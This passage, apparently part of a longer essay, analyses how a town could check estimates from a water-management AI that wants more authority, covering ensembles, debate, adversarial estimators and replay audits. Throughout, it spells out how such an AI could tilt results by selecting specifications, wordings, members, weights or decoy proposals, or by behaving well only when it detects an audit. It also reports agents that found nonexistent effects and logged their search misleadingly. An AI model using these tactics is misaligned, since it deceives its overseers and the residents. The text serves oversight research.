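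The AI's interest may also differ from that of Spiess's investigator, who wants an estimate close to some figure, because the AI needs only an estimate above 50 per cent. If the true share is 47 per cent, an unbiased method with a typical error of 5 points gives the AI a 27 per cent chance of such an estimate, and one with a typical error of 20 points gives it a 44 per cent chance. The AI would therefore prefer the less accurate method. To prevent this, the council would need to limit the size of the errors as well as the bias, and it can't observe either.

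### Objections and replies

Someone can choose a method for the answer they expect it to give, even before running it. Suppose the AI has seen 20 specifications used on earlier questions and knows which tend to give high estimates. If this tendency accounts for half the variance of their errors, the AI can commit to the specification with the strongest such tendency and expect an estimate of 53.6 per cent. It would get a false majority about 82 per cent of the time while following the plan exactly.

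Someone other than the AI should write the plan. The council could also use one method for many questions, including some where the AI gains from a no, so that a method that always leaned towards yes would sometimes hurt it. This wouldn't stop a method that leaned towards automation. Gao and Xiao offer some reassurance about permitted sets. Their agents sometimes excluded options that a paper's own authors had used, but restoring those options raised the average share of specifications that supported a paper's claim only from 23 to 26 per cent. For 16 per cent of the claims, however, a single choice largely decided whether the claim held, and an AI with a stake in the answer would look for that choice.

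A plan also can't cover every question. If the town wrote its method for yes-or-no votes on the water system, the method may not work when the AI proposes to share control with a neighbouring town. Such cases need a new decision, and the council can say in advance who will make it and what happens in the meantime. If the operator keeps the power of approval until someone without a stake has extended the plan, the AI gains nothing by raising questions that the plan doesn't cover.

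External estimators are also subject to political pressure, since somebody appoints, pays and can dismiss them. Frankel proposes giving expert panels the kind of legal protection from dismissal that central bank governors have. Such protection can't remove the panel members' own opinions. But if a panel dislikes automation or distrusts the council, the AI did not choose that bias and can't easily adjust it from one question to the next. If the council knows about the bias, it can partly allow for it.

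Even a fully independent estimator can only answer the question it receives. Frankel describes how American politicians put false expiry dates on tax cuts they openly planned to extend, which forced the independent Congressional Budget Office to forecast a limited loss of revenue. Similarly, the water AI could propose a one-year trial that it expects the council to renew every year. The polling firm might correctly find a majority for the trial, even though most residents would have rejected a permanent change. The council could guard against this by having the firm write the question or requiring a new estimate before each renewal.

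## Combining many estimates

An outside estimator, or a method fixed in advance, still leaves the council relying on a single figure that may be wrong. It could instead collect many estimates and combine them, in what statisticians call an ensemble. This would take four steps:

1. Choose the members. They might be 20 specifications that use different language models, surveys and question formats.
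2. Run each one separately, so that no member's result affects another's.
3. Combine the results by taking the mean, the median (the middle figure) or the most cautious figure, which here is the lowest.
4. Compare the combined figure with 50 per cent and decide.

The rule for combining estimates can determine the answer. If three members of a council estimate the yes share at 44, 46 and 63 per cent, the mean is 51, the median is 46 and the lowest is 44, so only the mean shows a majority for yes. The median protects against one wild estimate, while the lowest figure won't overstate the yes share as long as at least one member's estimate isn't too high.

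### What averaging removes

Suppose the estimates are right on average, each has a typical error of $s$, and any two members' errors have a correlation of $r$. The variance of the mean of $K$ estimates, which is the square of its typical error, is

$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from error that all the members share and so doesn't average out. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which 47 per cent would have voted yes and each estimate has a typical error of 5 points. Each cell gives the typical error of the mean and the chance that the mean shows a false majority.

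| Members | Independent errors | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points, 27% | 5.0 points, 27% | 5.0 points, 27% |
| 3 | 2.9 points, 15% | 3.4 points, 19% | 4.1 points, 23% |
| 10 | 1.6 points, 3% | 2.6 points, 13% | 3.7 points, 21% |
| 20 | 1.1 points, under 1% | 2.4 points, 11% | 3.6 points, 20% |

If members' errors are independent, 20 members almost never produce a false majority. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a false majority still appears about one time in five, and using a thousand members would hardly reduce that. Researchers often describe this effect with the effective number of members, the number of independent members whose mean would be equally precise. For $K$ members whose errors have correlation $r$, it is $K/(1+(K-1)r)$, so 20 members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

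### How much error language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random mistakes would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A council that uses the best model from each of several developers therefore can't assume that their errors will be independent.

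Later studies measured panels of language models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked several panels which of two answers was better.

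| Study | Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

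The three models in the fourth row come from different companies, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Yet they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent but did not always make the verdicts more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3 per cent to the strong models' 68.0 per cent.

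These tasks are quite different from predicting a vote, and models sometimes disagree more about groups of people. Five models, for example, couldn't agree whether a briefing would raise or lower hostility. But models can also share an error about public opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used daily predictions that models made during the 2024 American election. All nine of the configurations that could be compared overestimated how many voters viewed Kamala Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60 per cent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, so averaging would have preserved most of the error. The errors about Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Newer models might do better, and these had to give a percentage directly, without simulating voters.

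Simulating voters can introduce its own shared error. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that all three models it tested chose socially desirable answers more often than real respondents did. If the town's residents see support for new technology as the respectable view, every simulated group might lean towards yes.

### Agreement and shared error

Suppose all 20 of the town's estimates lie between 50 and 54 per cent. They would fit a town where 52 per cent would have voted yes and the members share no error. They would fit a town where 47 per cent would have voted yes, and every member is 5 points too high, equally well. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general. If $q$ is the truth and $e_j$ is member $j$'s error, the estimate is $q+e_j$. For any number $h$,

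$$q+e_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h),$$

so the same estimates are consistent with a different truth and a different shared error. No calculation that uses only the estimates can separate the two. Disagreement among the members measures the rest of their error, and its average size is

$$s^2(1-r)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

As $r$ rises, the members agree more closely while their mean becomes less reliable.

The council therefore needs an outside measurement, such as a vote by a sample of residents shielded from the AI. But the sample has its own error, which looks just like an error shared by the ensemble's members because it shifts every member's apparent miss by the same amount. For 400 people, the sampling error is about 2.5 points, which would make an ensemble with a typical error of 3.6 points appear to have one of 4.4.

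Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measurements with independent errors can solve this. For each question, the council would subtract each sample's result from the ensemble's mean, multiply the two differences, and average the products over many questions. The sampling errors then cancel, leaving the variance of the ensemble's own error. This wouldn't work if the two samples shared a fault, for example if the same sort of resident declined to take part in both.

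### Ensembles of reward models

AI developers have used ensembles for a similar purpose since at least 2023. A reward model scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. If developers spend too long training the language model to raise this score, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse by human standards.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human opinion and trained five small ones to imitate it. They then used the small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, picking by the mean score eventually led to worse answers. Picking by the lowest of the five scores avoided this, as did subtracting a penalty from the mean when the small models disagreed. When the researchers instead trained a language model on the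 scores, these more cautious rules reduced the problem, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that ensembles worked better when the members had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in the final stage. But even these members shared flaws. For instance, a language model trained to write factual summaries learned to make them too short, and one trained to be helpful overused stock formats. Unlike in the other study, taking the lowest score did worse than taking the mean or median.

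More recent work has found the same limit with members from different developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems using the average verdict of four models, including the one in training. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving.

Afrin and Shihab calculate that when someone picks the best of $n$ candidates by an ensemble's mean score, error in that mean inflates the winner's score by at most about $\sqrt{2v\ln n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the error. If the ensemble's members share errors, $v$ stays large however many members there are.

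In the town, the AI might have no control over the members but still choose something they all use, such as the wording of the question. Suppose it can try 20 wordings, and the ensemble's error changes independently from one to the next. The most favourable wording gives an average estimate of 49.1 per cent if the members' errors are independent of one another, and 53.8 per cent if they have a correlation of 0.5. These figures overstate what the AI could gain, since some of the shared error would probably stay the same whatever the wording.

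### Choosing the members

If the AI also chooses which estimates to combine, it can still tilt the result through that choice. Suppose it runs 20 specifications with a correlation of 0.5 and drops the five lowest as implausible. The chance of a false majority rises from 20 to 33 per cent, although the report still rests on 15 estimates.

Exclusions can tilt an ensemble even when nobody intends it. Parikh and colleagues had to leave out models that refused to predict the election, and they warn that the remaining models may be the ones that most readily give confident figures. One model refused to answer about Harris but not about Trump, so the set of models in the ensemble changed with the question. Filtering for quality has a similar effect. The AI auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study rejected 18 per cent of one model's analyses and 48 per cent of another's, which gave the first model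 more influence over the combined results.

The AI can also choose how to weight the estimates. Suppose three models estimate 52, 49 and 46 per cent. Equal weights give 49 per cent, but weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent give 50.5. The AI could justify these weights by saying that the first model is the newest or did best on past votes. Such weighting may improve accuracy only slightly. Kohli compared the panel's accuracy with what nine independent judges would have achieved, and found that established weighting methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, even when they could use the correct answers.

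Hossain and colleagues found that the best way to combine votes depends on whether most members share an error or only a small group does, so they trained a program to choose a method using some trusted examples. On eight new datasets, it chose a plain majority vote every time. This suggests that the town would lose little by naming the members in advance and weighting them equally. Doing so would also leave the AI with the fewest choices to make.

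### Publishing every estimate

The council could also report all the estimates instead of reducing them to one number. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and publishes all the results. A specification curve displays these estimates from lowest to highest, with a grid below showing which options produced each one.

Bertran and colleagues drew such a curve for their question about television news and political views. The estimates ran from negative to positive, and the grid showed how the analysts' choices had differed, such as in how many other factors they adjusted for and whether they pooled several election years. Suppose the town's curve has 240 estimates and 60 of them are above 50 per cent. If 55 of those 60 count ambiguous letters as favourable, the council would know that finding a majority depends mostly on how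 those letters are read, and could ask someone to reread them.

The share of estimates above 50 per cent depends on which runs the AI includes, so it is not the probability of a yes. If one of five language models produces a majority, the share is 20 per cent. If the AI runs that model at four temperatures and the others at one each, and all four runs show a majority, the share rises to 50 per cent without any new information about the residents. Curves for different voting rules also need to stay separate, because averaging them would not show which rule the town would have used.

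Bertran and colleagues describe a persistent dispute about who decides which specifications are reasonable, and how to stop people from choosing them to suit the results. One answer is to include anything that a competent analyst might defend. This makes it hard to hide an unwelcome estimate, but it treats bad methods the same as good ones. For example, it might be common practice to assume that young residents vote as often as pensioners, even if that is wrong for this town. Including a simulation that makes this assumption could make a clear result look doubtful.

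The alternative is to have experts remove the weaker specifications, which gives them much of the freedom that the town wanted to take from the AI. The experts could at least choose what to remove before anyone runs the specifications. The council could also publish the rejected specifications on a second curve. If both curves led to the same decision, the dispute over removing specifications wouldn't matter for that vote.

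### Acting on a range

If the published estimates fall on both sides of 50 per cent, the council needs a rule for what to do. The table compares three rules for 20 estimates with a typical error of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5.

| True yes share | Mean above 50: chance of a yes | All above 50: chance of a yes | Vote if the range crosses 50: chance of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 1% | under 1% | 20% |
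| 47% | 20% | under 1% | 81% |
| 55% | 92% | 35% | 65% |
| 60% | over 99% | 80% | 20% |

**Requiring all the estimates to agree** almost eliminates false majorities, but it would block the change about two times in three when 55 per cent of residents wanted it. The rule favours the existing arrangement, which may suit a town deciding whether to give an AI more authority. But if the AI already controlled the valves and the town was deciding whether to take them back, the rule would tend to leave the AI in charge.

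Agreement among estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. An AI that wanted a yes would try to narrow the range of estimates by keeping the ensemble small. The chance that every member shows a false majority is under 1 per cent with 20 members and 9 per cent with three. An opponent of the change could block it by adding a single pessimistic specification to widen the range.

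**Act on the most cautious estimate.** For a yes-or-no question, this is the same rule if a no counts as the cautious answer. It differs when the AI has to choose an amount. Suppose the estimates of the highest water pressure that residents would let the AI set without approval run from 4 to 6 bar. The AI would set it no higher than 4. The drawback is that one member of the ensemble determines the result, and the lowest estimate tends to fall as the ensemble grows. Someone must also decide which direction is cautious, since low pressure could leave houses on a hill without water.

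One method is to **minimise the worst regret**, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same circumstances. The council scores each option under each answer the town might have given, finds each option's largest regret, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Town would have said yes | Town would have said no |
|---|---|---|
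| Extend the AI's authority | 4 | −5 |
| Keep the operator's approval | 0 | 0 |

The worst regret is 5 for extending the authority and 4 for keeping the approval step, so the approval step stays. This rule has no built-in preference for the existing arrangement, because the choice would reverse if keeping the step had the higher worst regret. But the rule doesn't account for how many estimates favour each answer, and it depends on scores that somebody has to invent.

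The AI could also manipulate this rule by adding a proposal that it expects the rule to reject. Suppose it proposes to run the sewers as well, which scores 6 if the town would have said yes and −20 if it would have said no. The rule rejects this option because its worst regret is 20. But the possible score of 6 raises the worst regret for keeping the operator's approval to 6, while the worst regret for extending the AI's authority is still 5. The rule therefore now favours extending the AI's authority, which gives it control of the valves.

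**Asking the residents when the range crosses 50 per cent** would reserve real votes mostly for close questions, where estimates are least reliable. In the example, the range would cross 50 per cent about four times in five when true support was 47 per cent, but only one time in five when it was 40. The votes would cost the council money and delay its decisions, and it would have to keep the AI from influencing them. The AI would also have a reason to adjust the range. If it expected to lose a vote, it would try to get every estimate above 50. If the honest estimates were all below 50 but it thought it could win a campaign, it would look for one estimate above 50 to force a vote.

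Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, give a reason for this rule that doesn't depend on accuracy. They argue that procedures for settling conflicts of interest need to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that language models shouldn't replace them. People who lose a majority vote have a reason to accept the result because they can see how the votes produced it. They couldn't inspect a model's prediction in the same way, and in a close case the losers might be almost half the town. Voting also lets residents authorise the people or systems that act for them, and the debate beforehand gives them a chance to change one another's minds.

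This argument goes further than the rule because it applies even when every estimate is on the same side of 50 per cent. Lazar and Manuali think these democratic values matter much more for high-stakes decisions than for how a chatbot should converse, for example. They also acknowledge that many people are unwilling to spend much time deliberating. The town could therefore use estimates for bus routes and library hours, but hold a vote on control of the valves whatever the estimates showed.

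## Setting estimators against each other and auditing the search

An ensemble works best when its members are impartial. The council could instead assume that every estimator favors a side, and set two against each other. One, perhaps the water AI itself, would argue that the residents would have voted yes. The other would be rewarded for making the strongest case that they would have voted no. A judge, which could be the council, a panel of residents or a third AI, would hear both and decide. The council would hope that each side exposes what the other leaves out.

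### Why opposed interests can help

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when people with a stake will reveal everything a decision-maker needs. They assumed the evidence is verifiable, so a party can hold it back but can't invent it. A shrewd and well-informed council might then need no one to argue the other side. Suppose it knows that the AI wants a yes and has polled four districts. If the AI shows results from only three, the council can assume the fourth opposed the proposal, so the AI gains nothing by hiding that result.

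A council that takes evidence at face value, or doesn't know how much there is, can't reason this way. The town's council can't, because it knows how many districts the town has but not how many specifications the AI could have tried. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition generally doesn't solve this problem, though it can if the parties' interests are opposed enough. A second supplier that also hoped to sell the town automation would be little help.

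Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, studied parties with directly opposed interests who can each run experiments on a disputed question. If the question has only two possible answers and at least one party cares what the decision-maker learns, the decision-maker always learns the truth in equilibrium. A yes-or-no vote meets the two-answer condition, but the town's two estimators differ from the parties in the model, who have independent evidence about the truth. The estimators would share much of their data and some of their errors, and neither could run an experiment that reveals how the residents would have voted.

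Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave a different reason in *Advocates*, based on effort. Suppose the council pays one analyst to look for evidence on both sides, with a bonus if the evidence is strong enough to settle the matter. Once the analyst has found good evidence for a yes, looking for evidence for a no only puts the bonus at risk. Two advocates, each paid if their own side wins, both have a reason to keep looking. *Partisan Advocates* extends the idea to fees that depend on the evidence provided, and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

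Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to the payments in advance. The town would have to make the same commitment to the AI's opponent, because a council that hoped for a yes might be reluctant to pay for a convincing no.

### Unequal search

Advocates are rewarded for winning, so each side has a reason to try many specifications and present the most favourable one. Their exaggerations tend to cancel out if they search equally hard, but one side may have more computing power.

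Suppose again that 47 per cent would have voted yes, and that specifications have independent errors of 5 points. The AI presents its highest estimate, the opponent presents its lowest, and the judge splits the difference. If the AI tries $n$ specifications and the opponent tries $k$, the midpoint is on average

$$\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\,(m_n-m_k),$$

where $\theta$ is the 47 per cent, $\sigma$ the 5 points and $m_n$ the same average maximum as before.

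| AI tries | Opponent tries | AI's best case | Opponent's best case | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 56.3% | 37.7% | 47.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 56.3% | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 63.2% | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 63.2% | 37.7% | 50.4% |

When the AI and its opponent each get 20 tries, the midpoint shows a false majority about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for a single specification. When the AI gets 1,000 tries and the opponent gets 5, the average midpoint is above 50 per cent, which reverses the result. The opponent doesn't need to match the AI's 1,000 tries, because the first few matter most, but it would need about 30 to bring the average midpoint back to 50 per cent, and the judge would still be wrong half the time.

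If the specifications' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the AI's advantage shrinks, and 1,000 tries against 5 give 50.7 per cent. But the shared part of the error moves both best cases in the same direction, so the contest can't remove it.

The council could give both sides the same number of runs on the clerk's computer, but the AI could still test specifications elsewhere on its own copy of the data and bring only the best ones to the clerk. A judge who knew the real number of tries could allow for this, because 1,000 tries would typically produce a best case of 63.2 per cent in a town where the true figure is 47. The judge would need a reliable log of the search to know how many tries there were.

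### AI debate

The judge can make each side defend its specification while the other attacks it, instead of choosing a compromise between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this in 2018 for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people. Two AIs argue about the answer, a person judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. They proved, in a mathematical model, that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard problems this way if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

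*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that uses a software library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library the system runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

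Debaters arguing about the town's vote may also reach a fact that someone can look up. If the AI says that 52 per cent would have voted yes, its opponent can attack the turnout it assumed for young residents, and the judge can check past elections. But suppose the opponent says that the AI's readers support the proposal only because its bulletins flattered them. Even if the debaters narrow this down to one reader, no record shows how that person would have voted without the flattery. The judge can only form an opinion, and the more persuasive debater may win.

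Debate can also fail on questions with definite answers. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor would take impossibly long. So the opponent knows that one of the claims is false but not which one. If it challenges a range at random, the claim about that range will probably be true, and the dishonest debater will win. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it had come up in experiments.

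The water AI could similarly build its estimate from 200 small assumptions about turnout, wording and trust that each look reasonable. Its opponent would have a harder job than the one in the example, because it would have no quick test to show that the estimate was wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

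1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Let $p$ be the estimator's probability for that last claim, and let $o$ be 1 if the person judges it true and 0 if false. Let $a$ be 1 if the prover said that the probability was too low and −1 if it said too high. The prover then earns

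$$a\,(o-p),$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. Earlier rounds have similar payments, which reward the prover for catching the estimator in an inconsistency.

Suppose the prover and the estimator both know that one of 100 claims is false, but not which. The estimator gives each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 99 per cent is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can still give the whole argument a very low probability, because the argument needs all 100 claims to be true.

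Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims rarely change the conclusion. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion must change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which broke the main theorem, and three of the authors later fixed it.)

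In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. By the same reasoning, if a share $s$ of residents would have voted yes, then

$$\rho=\frac{s}{s-0.5}.$$

This is 3.5 for a yes share of 70 per cent and 26 for a share of 52 per cent. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. With $d=2$, that is about 1/43 at 70 per cent and 1/17,576 at 52 per cent. A prover that is right about a narrow majority is therefore guaranteed almost no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject a sound argument than accept an unsound one. The town might make the same choice if a rejected argument left the operator in place, but it would learn least from the method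 in close votes.

The mathematics also treats the person's last verdict as correct. But a verdict on a hypothetical vote may be only an opinion, and the researchers list systematic errors in human judgement among their open problems. Residents shielded from the AI could supply some verdicts by actually voting, but only on the few questions for which the town arranged such a vote.

### Experiments on questions of judgement

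Researchers usually test debate on questions with known answers, so that they can score the judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19, on which many people already held strong views. Human judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single AI adviser, and those with mainstream beliefs improved most, by 15.2 per cent. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. But the AI judges could have learned the facts about COVID-19 in training, and no AI could learn the result of a vote that never took place that way.

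In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Their accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that increase could easily be due to chance. If weaker AI judges don't benefit in the same way, the town can't save money by giving the judging to a small model.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) is closer to the town's problem because it used subjective questions, for which nobody could calculate the judge's accuracy. The finding in its title would help the town if the debaters' beliefs about the residents were right. If both debaters wrongly believed that people welcome new technology, the one arguing for yes would have an unfair advantage.

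According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested four kinds of oversight and found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but that all four became less reliable as the supervised AI grew stronger. The 2025 paper also assumed that both debaters would argue in earnest. If the town used two copies of the water AI, and a yes would give both copies control of the valves, the one arguing for no might not try very hard.

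No judge in these experiments had to estimate how a group would have voted. The experiments give some reason to prefer a debate to a single adviser on disputed facts, but little reason to trust the judge's verdict when the available facts don't settle the question.

### Replaying the analyst

An auditor can also ignore the arguments and examine how the AI chose its estimate. Reading the log is not enough on its own, since the AI auditor in Bertran and colleagues' study read full transcripts and still passed many analyses that came from a deliberate search. But because an AI analyst is a program, an auditor can reset it, give it slightly different data, and see whether it makes the same choice.

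*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) turned this into a statistical correction for analyses that report a p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Suppose an agent calculates a p-value, $p$, and reports that analysis with probability $1-p$, otherwise reporting a different one. The agent is then more likely to report the analysis when its result is stronger. If there is no real effect and the agent reports this analysis, the p-value is below 0.05 in 9.75 per cent of cases instead of 5 per cent.

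The procedure measures how strongly an agent leans:

1. Let the agent finish, and keep the program it wrote for its chosen analysis.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run that program on each.
3. Separate the subsamples that give a p-value at least as low as the original from those that give a higher one.
4. Restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with its original prompt and no memory of the first run, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

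Let $u$ be the original p-value. Let $a_1$ be the share of restarts that choose the same analysis when the data favour it, and $a_0$ the share when they don't. The corrected p-value is

$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both cases, the corrected p-value is $u$. In one test, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare in 46 countries, and reported a negative relationship with a p-value of 0.0123. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. The corrected p-value was therefore about 0.030, which is weaker evidence but still below 0.05. The agent's log was misleading about the search. The agent described it as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but then picked the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate".

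### Tests with nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an invented job-support programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured at two dates. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome and other details. They also used data from three real studies, in which they assigned people an imaginary treatment or shuffled the record of who received the real one. In further simulations, the programme raised employment. The table shows how often each test found a significant effect.

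| Data | Agent's own p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented programme, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction removed nearly all the false findings but also missed some real effects. A test of employment chosen in advance would have found the smaller effect 78.8 per cent of the time.

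Stronger models also reported effects that did not exist. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 54 per cent of the simulated trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 per cent and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent. But on data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its most striking result, and the replays showed no sign of selection. So an AI that passes an audit on one question could still search for a favourable answer on another.

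Asking the AI how many analyses it tried isn't a good substitute for replaying it. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and used a standard adjustment for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, the model's count ranged from 6 to 194.

### Replaying the water AI

An auditor could run the same kind of replay on the town's estimate. Suppose the AI reports a majority, and the auditor restarts it on 400 random subsamples of the survey responses and letters. The specification the AI originally chose shows a majority in 200 of the subsamples and no majority in the other 200. If the AI chooses that specification again in 60 of the first 200 and 20 of the second, it is three times as likely to choose the specification when the result is a majority.

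This would be good evidence that the answer affects the AI's choice, but it wouldn't tell the council the true yes share. The correction works for p-values because their distribution is known when there is no effect, but nobody knows how a specification's errors about a hypothetical vote are distributed. And if every specification counts support won by flattery as genuine, replaying the AI won't reveal the error.

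The procedure also depends on several assumptions that may fail in the town:

- **The data consist of independent units.** The researchers could treat each trial participant as one unit. The town's residents influence one another, and many of their letters quote the same bulletin.
- **The agent leans about as strongly on a subsample as on the full data.** In the simulated trials, subsamples had a tenth of the participants. If an AI searches harder when it has more data, extra replays won't fix the mismatch.
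- **The agent sometimes repeats its choice.** In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, it never chose the original analysis again, so the researchers could not estimate a corrected p-value.
- **The agent reports its work accurately.** It has to write correct code, describe its analysis truthfully and recognise when two analyses match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent", which is a lot to ask of an AI that the council is auditing for bias. For weaker models they recommend a better one to check the matches, and the town should use an outside checker anyway.

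The replayed program must also behave as it did the first time. Its choices can vary at random, because the procedure measures how often it makes each one, but its circumstances must be the same. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent time trying to explain the mismatch, so the researchers corrected the documentation. The water AI might notice much more, such as that its memory of the past two years is missing or that nobody is waiting for an answer. If it can recognise an audit and searches only when control of the valves is really at stake, it will look honest in every replay.

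Replays also can't detect a tilt that doesn't depend on the data. A habit learned in training, such as always dropping undecided residents, will appear in both favourable and unfavourable subsamples, so the AI will seem to have no tilt.

### What an auditor would need

To audit an estimate in this way, the auditor would need:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings, tools, instructions and stored memory as they were before the estimate;
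- the original survey responses and letters, not the AI's summaries of them;
- the code for the reported estimate and a log of every run, including those that crashed or that the AI abandoned;
- records of computing use that someone other than the AI keeps, to reveal searches missing from the log;
- a copy of the AI's working environment with no sign that the run is an audit;
- enough computing time for several hundred full reruns.

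The reruns would take the most time, because in some of the experiments an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its finished program took to run. The town also may not be able to get complete logs, since GPT models return only summaries of their internal reasoning.

To look for habits the model learned in training, the auditor would need the developer's records of how it scored the model. In particular, the auditor would check whether estimates that gave the AI more authority also led to higher scores. The town could make access to these records a condition of buying the system, since it has the most bargaining power before the purchase.
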